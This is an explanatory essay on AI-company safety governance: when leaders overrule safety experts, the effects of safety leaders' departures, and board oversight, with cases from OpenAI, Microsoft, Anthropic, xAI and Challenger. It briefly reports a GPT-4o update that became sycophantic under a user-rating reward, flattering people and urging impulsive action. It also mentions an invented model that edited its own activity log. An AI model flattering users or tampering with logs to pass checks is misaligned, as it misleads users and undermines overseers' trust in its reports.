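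In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. Leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home, six people at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then herself.

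OpenAI does not dispute the basic account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reports that the company banned the account without referring it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. The company told the Journal that it also weighs users' privacy and the distress that a needless police visit can cause.

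It is less clear whether the leaders overruled their experts or settled an argument among them. The Journal reports that "some" employees wanted to call the police, which suggests that others did not. In Fortune's retelling (2026), the dozen staff seem to have made the decision themselves.

Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that people who were at the school filed 30 complaints on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overrode the recommendation. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but may not have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim that Lehane was involved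 "absolutely false" and said that he oversees the investigators and the legal department himself. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon did not say who made the decision.

British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province relies on the people who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm their account. In early December a judge ordered the release of the shooter's chats (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The chats should help outsiders judge how alarming the messages looked, but they won't show who made the decision. OpenAI then asked the courts to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the kind of duty to warn that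 a psychotherapist has (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)).

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria to allow for users who may be dangerous even if they don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today, which is in effect what the overruled employees had argued for.

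O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about when the changes took effect. If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have reviewed the referrals it had rejected and reported this one. O'Leary does not mention any such review. It would have been quick if OpenAI had a list of the cases in which staff had argued for a referral.

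A referral might not have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over her mental health and temporarily removed guns from it. But OpenAI's ban did not even keep her off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account that the company discovered only after the attack.

### Good data against an uneasy feeling

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

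OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company launched a model update despite some testers' doubts. Before a launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and a week later it described the launch as "the wrong call".

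OpenAI does not report that any tester asked for a delay, so "outweighed" is fairer than "overruled". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, uses the stronger word because he thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

The user data were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so a model trained on them will tend to do well even if it has become sycophantic. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from a different source, so it deserved more weight than another favourable score would have.

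OpenAI responded by making behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, a reason to block a launch. It promised to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", and began adding tests for sycophancy. But somebody still has to decide whether a sense that the model is "slightly off" is enough to stop a release.

### A week of testing in May 2024

GPT-4o's original release a year earlier was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported in July of that year, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that staff squeezed the tests into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and that employees complained. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

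A member of the team responsible for the tests, who also spoke anonymously, gave a milder account. He said a week had been enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". He had expected the problem and in April had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little time to analyse the results. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful, and the company promised more time in future.

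A shorter review makes a good result weaker evidence that a model is safe, even though nobody here rejected an expert's finding and staff had expected the model to pass. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and each day of testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding the problem if it exists. The chance that the model has the problem is still about 3 per cent after five clean days, and about 1 per cent after fifteen. In both cases the testers would report that they had found nothing, and a busy executive might not ask how long they had looked.

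The fallback plan was a good idea because it gave the leaders something else to launch, which made a bad result much easier to act on. It could help only with problems the tests found within the week.

### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve uses of OpenAI's new models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for that approval. The Verge reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the test in a 2024 letter to OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, later testified about it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She thought the test carried little risk but set a bad precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

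Microsoft's reasons for not waiting and the names of the people who decided are not public. In February 2023, the company told Semafor about chat tests in India with "earlier models" from late 2020, but this doesn't explain what happened with GPT-4. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes how users in India had complained about the chatbot by November 2022, but hardly anyone elsewhere noticed until it behaved strangely after its wider launch.

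The test also contributed to the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Windows Central cites a report that Altman had failed to mention the test to the board, a claim OpenAI's lead counsel disputed.

Rejected advice can at least be compared with what happened later, but when a company skips the review, nobody can say what the experts would have found. The joint board might well have approved the India test, perhaps with a limit on conversation length, which Microsoft had to impose in 2023 anyway.

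Microsoft went ahead with Bing's wider launch despite OpenAI's warning about releasing the chatbot too early, according to Siasat's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints, letting hot gas escape. Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been at any earlier launch.

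NASA managers on the conference call objected strongly, arguing that the link with cold was unproven because gas had also leaked past the seals on a warm day. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, had kept arguing against the launch, but Thiokol's managers decided without them to recommend going ahead.

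In a normal launch review, the contractor had to satisfy NASA that its rocket was ready. Boisjoly and Lund told the presidential commission on the accident that this time they felt they had to prove it was not ready. They couldn't, because nobody had flown the rockets in such cold.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose that proving a launch safe means showing that the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent, and proving it dangerous means showing that the chance is above 50 per cent. If the evidence only narrows the chance to between 5 and 30 per cent, neither side can prove its case. The launch then goes ahead if the engineers have to prove danger, and waits if the managers have to prove safety. A leader can therefore overrule the experts without disputing anything they say, by asking them to prove that the launch is dangerous.

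Something similar happened with the April 2025 update. The favourable data made a launch the default, and the testers would have needed more than a feeling to stop it. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals puts some of the burden of proof back on those who want to release. For severe risks, though, its leadership can still decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

The burden of proof should not always fall on the side that sees less danger. An expert who is wrong about holding back a product mostly harms the company, but one who is wrong about sending the police to a teenager's home harms the teenager. Companies have good reasons to require some evidence of danger before reporting someone, even if OpenAI required too much in June 2025.

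### Why outcomes can mislead

People mostly hear about an overruled warning when something goes wrong afterwards, so these cases don't show that leaders should always listen to their experts. Suppose that leaders overrule 100 warnings and five of those decisions end badly. Reporters find out about all five, but only one of the other 95. The public then knows of six overrulings, and 83 per cent of those ended badly, compared with 5 per cent of all 100.

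The India test and the May 2024 testing dispute are rare examples of cases that became public without leading to a known disaster. The public learned of them through former employees, anonymous sources and a lawsuit, and many similar decisions have probably never come out.

A low rate of bad outcomes after leaders overrule warnings doesn't show that they were right to do so, because a warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably false, as with the hypothetical engineer's 3 per cent doubt. Looking at the warnings that leaders accepted wouldn't be enough either, because a company that holds back a model rarely learns whether the model would have caused harm.

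People can also come to accept a danger because they have been lucky so far. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and every crew had come home even though the O-rings were damaged on several flights. Each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable.

The engineers' evidence had a selection problem. In looking for a link between cold and damage, they and NASA concentrated on the flights that had damaged seals, some of which had launched in warm weather. The pattern became obvious when the commission later included the flights without damage. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had some heat damage to the seals, but only three of the far more numerous warmer launches did.

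To judge whether a company's leaders are right to reject warnings, an assessor would need a list of every warning they rejected, including the unremarkable ones. It would help if the expert and the leader had each written down, before the outcome was known, how likely they thought serious harm was. If the experts had put the risk at about 5 per cent each time and roughly five in 100 cases led to serious harm, their estimates were good. A leader who had put it at 0.1 per cent each time would appear to have greatly underestimated it. With only a handful of cases, though, luck could easily hide the difference.

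### Costs the experts don't count

Someone also has to weigh harms outside the experts' field. An investigator who specialises in violent threats may be excellent at spotting a dangerous user but no better than others at deciding how many police visits to people who pose no threat are acceptable.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. As a purely hypothetical example, say one in 100,000 of them writes something similarly alarming in a year, and one in 1,000 of those people goes on to attack someone. If OpenAI reported them all, it would send the police 5,000 reports, about 14 a day, and five would concern a future attacker. Even if every correct report prevented an attack, there would be 999 needless reports for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that. If only one correct report in ten prevented an attack, there would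 be nearly 10,000 needless reports for each one prevented, and people might reasonably disagree about whether that was acceptable.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should be more open about how they decide whether to report users to the police, rather than report more of them. Companies could do both, but a safety expert who wants to report more users is also making a judgement about privacy.

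Leaders therefore have a stronger case for overruling experts when they disagree about whether a risk justifies action than when they disagree about the size of the risk. A chief executive might say, "I accept your estimate that one in 1,000 of these users is dangerous, but I don't think that justifies a police visit." That is a judgement about values, and the chief executive may be the right person to make it. If the chief executive instead says the figure is one in a million, the experts are entitled to ask for evidence.

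Giving every expert a final veto would create its own problems. People blame reviewers for approving something harmful but rarely notice when they block something useful, so a nervous reviewer has a reason to refuse too often. An expert could also use a veto to delay a rival team's model or win an argument about research priorities. Even a veto used in good faith changes how people behave, as in the German agencies where teams cut back their projects before the officers saw them.

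### Making an overruling reviewable

Leaders will sometimes be right to overrule their experts, so a company needs a way to tell afterwards, and preferably beforehand, whether a particular decision was reasonable. For that it needs written reasons, a named decision-maker and a way to appeal. The table shows how much of this is publicly known in each case, though the companies may have better records that they haven't published.

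| Case | Reasons | Named decider | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 | The account did not meet the threshold for a referral; OpenAI explained this after the shooting | No, only "leaders" | None known |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good test results and user data; OpenAI explained this a week after launch | No | None known |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | A fixed launch date | Partly; Murati and other leaders agreed the fallback plan | None known |
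| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | None known | No, only Microsoft | None known |
| Challenger, 1986 | A written recommendation to launch, with technical arguments | Yes; Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, signed it | None used |

Written reasons are most useful if the leader writes them before the outcome is known. The leader should quote the experts' advice, state whether the disagreement is about the risk or the costs, and explain what new information would change the decision. "The account does not meet our threshold" is a weak reason by itself if the argument is about whether the threshold is sensible.

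A named decision-maker would have prevented much of the dispute over Tumbler Ridge. More than 30 sets of plaintiffs and a provincial government are now suing OpenAI, and the public argument is partly about whether Lehane, Altman or somebody else rejected the referral. A log entry with a name and a date would probably show who did.

The Challenger launch shows that reasons and a signature are not enough. Kilminster signed Thiokol's recommendation to launch, but the most senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know that the engineers had objected. An appeal would have taken the disagreement to them. An appeal works only if the person who hears it does not report to the person who made the decision, and if the experts can reach that person before the decision takes effect.

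OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that users can appeal if the company bans their accounts. It describes no similar right for an investigator who recommends calling the police and is overruled. With such a right, the OpenAI employees who wanted to report Van Rootselaar would have had more than seven months to appeal, whereas Thiokol's engineers had only one night.

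## When safety leaders leave

Safety leaders can resign when they lose an argument, but they also leave for better offers or because the company moves them to another job. The company can usually appoint a successor, who takes over the formal role but not the influence the previous leader had built up. OpenAI has the best-documented record of such departures, and it often dissolved or reorganised the leader's team as well.

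### What a successor can inherit

A new head of safety inherits the title, the files and whatever powers the written policy gives the post, but much of what makes someone effective in the job is not in that policy.

Some of what a departing safety leader knows is not written down. In the invented example of the model that edited its own activity log, the head of safety may remember a similar trace from last year and know which passing results from the test software to distrust. She can teach her successor much of this if they overlap for a few weeks. If she leaves on the day she resigns, her successor has to work it out from the logs.

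A safety leader also has access to the people who make decisions. She can lose those contacts in a reshuffle, as the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study did. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until autumn 2024, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, according to Fortune (2024). When she left, both sides lost an arbiter who knew the history of their disputes. Her successor could attend the same meetings but would have to earn the same trust.

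Safety researchers need a lot of computing power, and product teams want the same chips. A respected leader can sometimes secure more than the budget provides, but a successor can count only on what the company has already allocated.

A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that they "could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it, or who was working on it. When promises are this hard to track, one can lapse because the person who remembers it leaves, without anyone deciding to break it. Past promises should be the easiest thing for a departing leader to pass on, because a company can keep a list of them.

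An informal veto is the hardest power for a departing safety leader to pass on. Colleagues may hold back a launch because one person objects, even though no rule requires it. They respect that person's judgement, and perhaps also fear the damage a public resignation would do. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, then head of preparedness, was at one point the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". A new leader is unlikely to have the same influence, because colleagues would mostly see a threat to resign in the second month as a sign of a bad appointment.

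### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed them for severe risks, and Superalignment worked on how to control future AI that is more intelligent than people.

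OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, moving the remaining researchers to other groups.

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute". Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never received the promised share of compute. The company was therefore already failing to keep its promise while both leaders were in post. If a co-founder could not get the company to honour a public promise, a less senior successor was unlikely to.

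John Schulman, also a co-founder, took over alignment research after the split, but he too left about three months later, joining Anthropic in August 2024.

Some people thought the merger was sensible. The Information reported at the time that several AI safety experts had always considered Superalignment's separation from the rest of OpenAI's research a possible problem. It also noted that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman.

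OpenAI later dissolved two smaller teams. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and the company distributed his staff among other teams. It also moved the seven members of the Mission Alignment team to other teams in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July.

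### Preparedness

Three people have led preparedness at OpenAI since late 2023, and the post was also vacant for a long period. Mądry, an MIT professor, held it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him, without a public announcement, to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. In spring 2025 Candela stepped down and became what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team, because he wanted to write code again after years of management. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and spread the preparedness work across several teams.

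The post then had no permanent holder for about ten months, longer than any of its three previous holders had stayed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Candela had meanwhile moved to lead recruiting. OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful, according to Fortune (2025). Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to fill it in February 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that he moved about five months later to a narrower job on AI that improves itself. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team still exists, but they agree that separate senior staff are now responsible for the main risks.

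The process continued with nobody in the post, and in July 2025 OpenAI for the first time treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High for biological and chemical risk. This is decent evidence that a committee with written duties can work without a particular leader. But Agarwal was arguably doing much of the old job, and she left OpenAI in July 2026.

The commitments changed during these handovers. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework a few weeks after Candela stepped down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update, but pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Candela had helped prepare the revision, so his departure does not explain the change, but neither he nor Mądry was still in the post to answer for it.

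### Safety systems

Lilian Weng was OpenAI's safety lead until she left in November 2024. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined the company as a safety analyst in 2021, succeeded her as head of safety systems. On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that he was leaving too.

According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

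By 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to her. If her appointment was still temporary, she was in a weak position to oppose a launch, because the people she might annoy would help decide whether she kept the job.

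Mark Chen, the chief research officer, defended the merger by saying that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. His other reason, quoted by Gizmodo, was that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. His argument has some merit. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and that its members may know less about a model than the people building it.

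Glaese now answers for both research and safety, and so loses some independence. Early influence may matter more than independence when a problem is easy to fix during training. It probably matters less in the last week before a launch, when the only useful advice may be not to launch.

The attack on Hugging Face also came at a bad time, just days after the news about Heidecke. In July, Achiam resigned, Agarwal left and Scandinaro changed jobs. Nothing suggests that these changes delayed the response, since OpenAI did not notice the attack until 19 July. But an employee with a concern that month might have struggled to work out whom to tell.

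### Handovers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's first change of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) was much less disruptive. When it revised its policy in October 2024, the company announced that Jared Kaplan would succeed his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, who had held the post for about a year and would now concentrate on his work as chief technology officer. McCandlish stayed at the company, so Kaplan could ask him why he had interpreted a rule in a particular way. Kaplan was also already senior enough to get a hearing from the chief executive. Anthropic kept the post and its reporting duties, and advertised a separate job coordinating the teams that carry out the policy.

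This is only weak evidence that the post would survive a sudden resignation. McCandlish didn't leave, and Anthropic has a limited number of co-founders. An outsider hired as RSO would inherit the written duties but would have to build an informal veto from nothing.

Google DeepMind took at least a year to change chief executives. Demis Hassabis had been passing daily responsibility for the Gemini models to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief AI architect, long before he gave up the top job on 5 August 2026, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. Staff learned of both men's new roles from messages by Pichai and Hassabis, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. A slow handover gives the successor time to learn while the predecessor can still correct mistakes, but it can also mislead people about who is in charge.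 For much of that year, an outsider with a concern about Gemini would have named Hassabis as the person to tell, although Kavukcuoglu was increasingly running it.

xAI lost three people with safety roles within a few weeks around the end of 2025. They were Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's behaviour. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, an article on a little-known website, points out that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour by early January.

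None of the three gave a reason for leaving, and it would be rash to conclude that their departures caused the scandal. Both may have the same cause. A former employee said that Elon Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If that is right, the three may have had little influence even before they left.

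### The truck factor

Software developers use a project's truck factor as a rough measure of its dependence on key people. It is the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project stalled.

In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Guilherme Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They used the history of changes to identify each file's main authors. Then they simulated removing the developers who had written the most, one at a time, until more than half of the files had no main author left. In 65 per cent of the projects, this took only one or two people.

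Avelino and other co-authors later studied what happens when those people leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) covers 1,932 popular projects, of which 315 (16 per cent) had lost all their key developers. New developers took over and kept 128 of those (41 per cent) going. Many of these new developers said their main difficulties were lack of time and getting permission to change the code.

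These figures are only a rough guide to AI companies. Who wrote a file is an imperfect measure of who understands it, and only about half of the developers who gave the first study a usable answer agreed, at least partly, with its estimate for their project. A company should recover more often because it can pay for a replacement, which most volunteer projects can't. But anyone can read open-source code, whereas much of what a safety team knows is in confidential files or in people's heads. The difficulty with permission applies to both, because a successor who understands the test results still needs the authority to hold up a release.

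A company's truck factor may also differ by task. Five people might be able to run a biological test while only one can get the chief executive to listen to the result.

### Joint departures

A company can reduce the risk from departures by having more qualified people. Suppose three people can judge whether a model is safe to release, and each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If their departures are independent and the company replaces nobody during the year, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

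If there is also a 10 per cent chance of an event that removes everyone, such as a rival hiring the whole team, the chance of losing all three experts rises to 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.008), or about 10.7 per cent. This is because the company keeps at least one expert only if that event does not happen and the three do not all leave separately.

| Qualified people | Chance of losing all, separate departures only | Chance of losing all, with a 10% chance of a joint departure |
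|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A second expert is worth having because they cut the risk by about half, even with the joint event. After the third, extra experts barely help, because the total risk can't fall below 10 per cent. The company would do better to make the joint event less likely. With three experts, halving the probability of that event would reduce the total risk to about 5.8 per cent.

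The 10 per cent figure is invented, but people do leave together. A group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. Both leaders of Superalignment resigned in the same week. In May 2024 OpenAI put five technical leaders on its new Safety and Security Committee, and Obsolete found that only two were still in the same or similar roles eleven months later. Weng and Schulman both later joined Thinking Machines, the start-up that Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

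Several members of a safety team can leave around the same time without planning it together. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, said the departures were not coordinated. Colleagues who lose faith in the same leaders, or hear from the same recruiters, can easily decide to leave within a few months of each other. A reorganisation can have much the same effect even if everyone stays at the company.

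Joint departures are also harder to recover from. If one of three experts leaves, the other two can train a newcomer, but if all three leave, the newcomers have to learn from documents, and nobody can tell them which ones are out of date.

### What a resignation tells outsiders

A safety leader's resignation may be a sign that oversight is failing, an ordinary job change, or a way of telling the public something.

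Salib, a law professor, made the case for alarm after the Superalignment departures. OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, so people who believed the risk was grave would leave only if the company had given up on safety. They were also unlikely to be just protecting their jobs, because they could have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable.

This argument is strong but goes a little too far. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he did not have to give up safety research to leave OpenAI. His move shows that he thought OpenAI had become a worse place for it, which is still a serious criticism from someone who had just led the team. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI (Hetzner, 2024). But polite farewells were not very informative at the time, because under OpenAI's exit agreements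 former staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company.

Ordinary turnover alone would produce many headlines about safety leaders leaving. If a company has six senior safety posts and each holder has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a year, at least one will leave in about 74 per cent of years, and three or more in about 10 per cent. A single departure without a stated reason therefore means less than a cluster, although a reorganisation or a rival's hiring spree can also cause a cluster.

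Executives outside safety leave too. OpenAI had lost twelve by mid-August 2026, according to a Business Insider count that TNW cites. Fortune (2026) lists the heads of its video app, science division and enterprise sales among the departures. A source told Axios that people saw the exits as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). In the year before February 2026, xAI lost its general counsel and chief financial officer, among others (Nolan, 2026). Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had pushed Heidecke out to speed up its launches.

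The better test is whether safety staff leave faster than their colleagues. In 2024, OpenAI lost nearly half of a safety group of 30 within months, far more than turnover of 20 per cent a year would produce. Ordinary turnover could explain that loss only if other research groups were shrinking almost as quickly. A count of exits also combines resignations with dismissals, such as the disputed ones at OpenAI in October 2026.

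*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of the choice safety leaders face. Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice), and loyalty makes them more willing to stay and argue. Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses those who would have complained most effectively. A safety team may therefore seem more content after several resignations only because its critics have left.

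Exit and voice also depend on each other. A threat to leave makes an objection harder to ignore, and much of a safety leader's informal veto probably comes from that threat. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect the objections and could discount them. A leader who does resign can no longer use the threat to influence decisions.

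A researcher who thinks that AI could kill everyone is no safer after resigning, unlike a customer who can avoid a bad restaurant by eating somewhere else. Hirschman argued that when leaving an organisation does not protect people from the harm it causes, exit makes sense mainly as a protest, with the person going on to oppose the organisation from outside.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that the two companies were focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). By the next day his post had more than 115 million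 views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that other people had been giving similar warnings for years with much less attention.

Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it does not make his forecast more accurate. He was a researcher, not the head of a safety function, so his departure did not leave Anthropic without someone to approve its models. His main complaint was about the race as a whole, which outsiders can't check in the way they could check a claim that Anthropic had skipped a test.

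Other departing staff have varied in how specifically they explained their reasons. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" when he resigned in February 2026, which left commentators to guess whether compromises on safety had prompted his resignation, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture when he left, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Leike's complaint about computing power was the easiest to check, because OpenAI had promised the team a definite share and reporters could ask whether the team had received it.

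A public resignation can reach far more people than an internal memo, but a person can make this protest only once at a given company. If Anthropic trains a more dangerous model next year, Coxon will be free to criticise it but will no longer see the internal test results. Any former colleagues who share his worries will also have one fewer ally inside the company.

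## Boards, outside reviewers and whistleblower law as checks

Anyone trying to restrain a powerful leader must learn about a problem in time and be able to act on it. Current checks on AI developers tend to be weak in one of these respects. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it gets most of its information from that executive's staff. METR has seen confidential evidence at Anthropic, but it can only publish its opinion. California can force OpenAI to hand over information and can sue it, but the state sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

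| Check | Main source of information | When it usually hears | What it can do to a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The executives it oversees | In briefings on major releases, or when it asks | Halt a release |
| Anthropic's Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Risk Report and staff comments on it | Usually after the decision | The Board can dismiss the CEO; the Trust elects some of the directors |
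| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Documents and data that Anthropic supplies | Weeks or months later | Publish criticism |
| Internal reporting channels | Employees | As soon as someone reports | Depends on who receives the report |
| California's attorney general | Company disclosures, whistleblowers and subpoenas | Often after the harm | Sue the company and seek court orders |

### The dismissal that lasted five days

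In November 2023 OpenAI's board had full legal authority over Sam Altman, the chief executive, but it could not make his dismissal last a week. At the time, a non-profit with six directors controlled the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, held two of the seats, and investors held none. On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day.

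Much of the board's evidence came from two technical leaders who worked under Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in 2025 that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors had no good way to check what he told them until people close to him came forward.

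The directors then lost the support of Microsoft and most of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group and was ready to hire their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Staff also had money at stake, because a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion might have collapsed without Altman. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

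Nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman, but key-person dependence had left them unable to make him leave. If they had held firm, they might have controlled a company with valuable models and almost nobody to run them.

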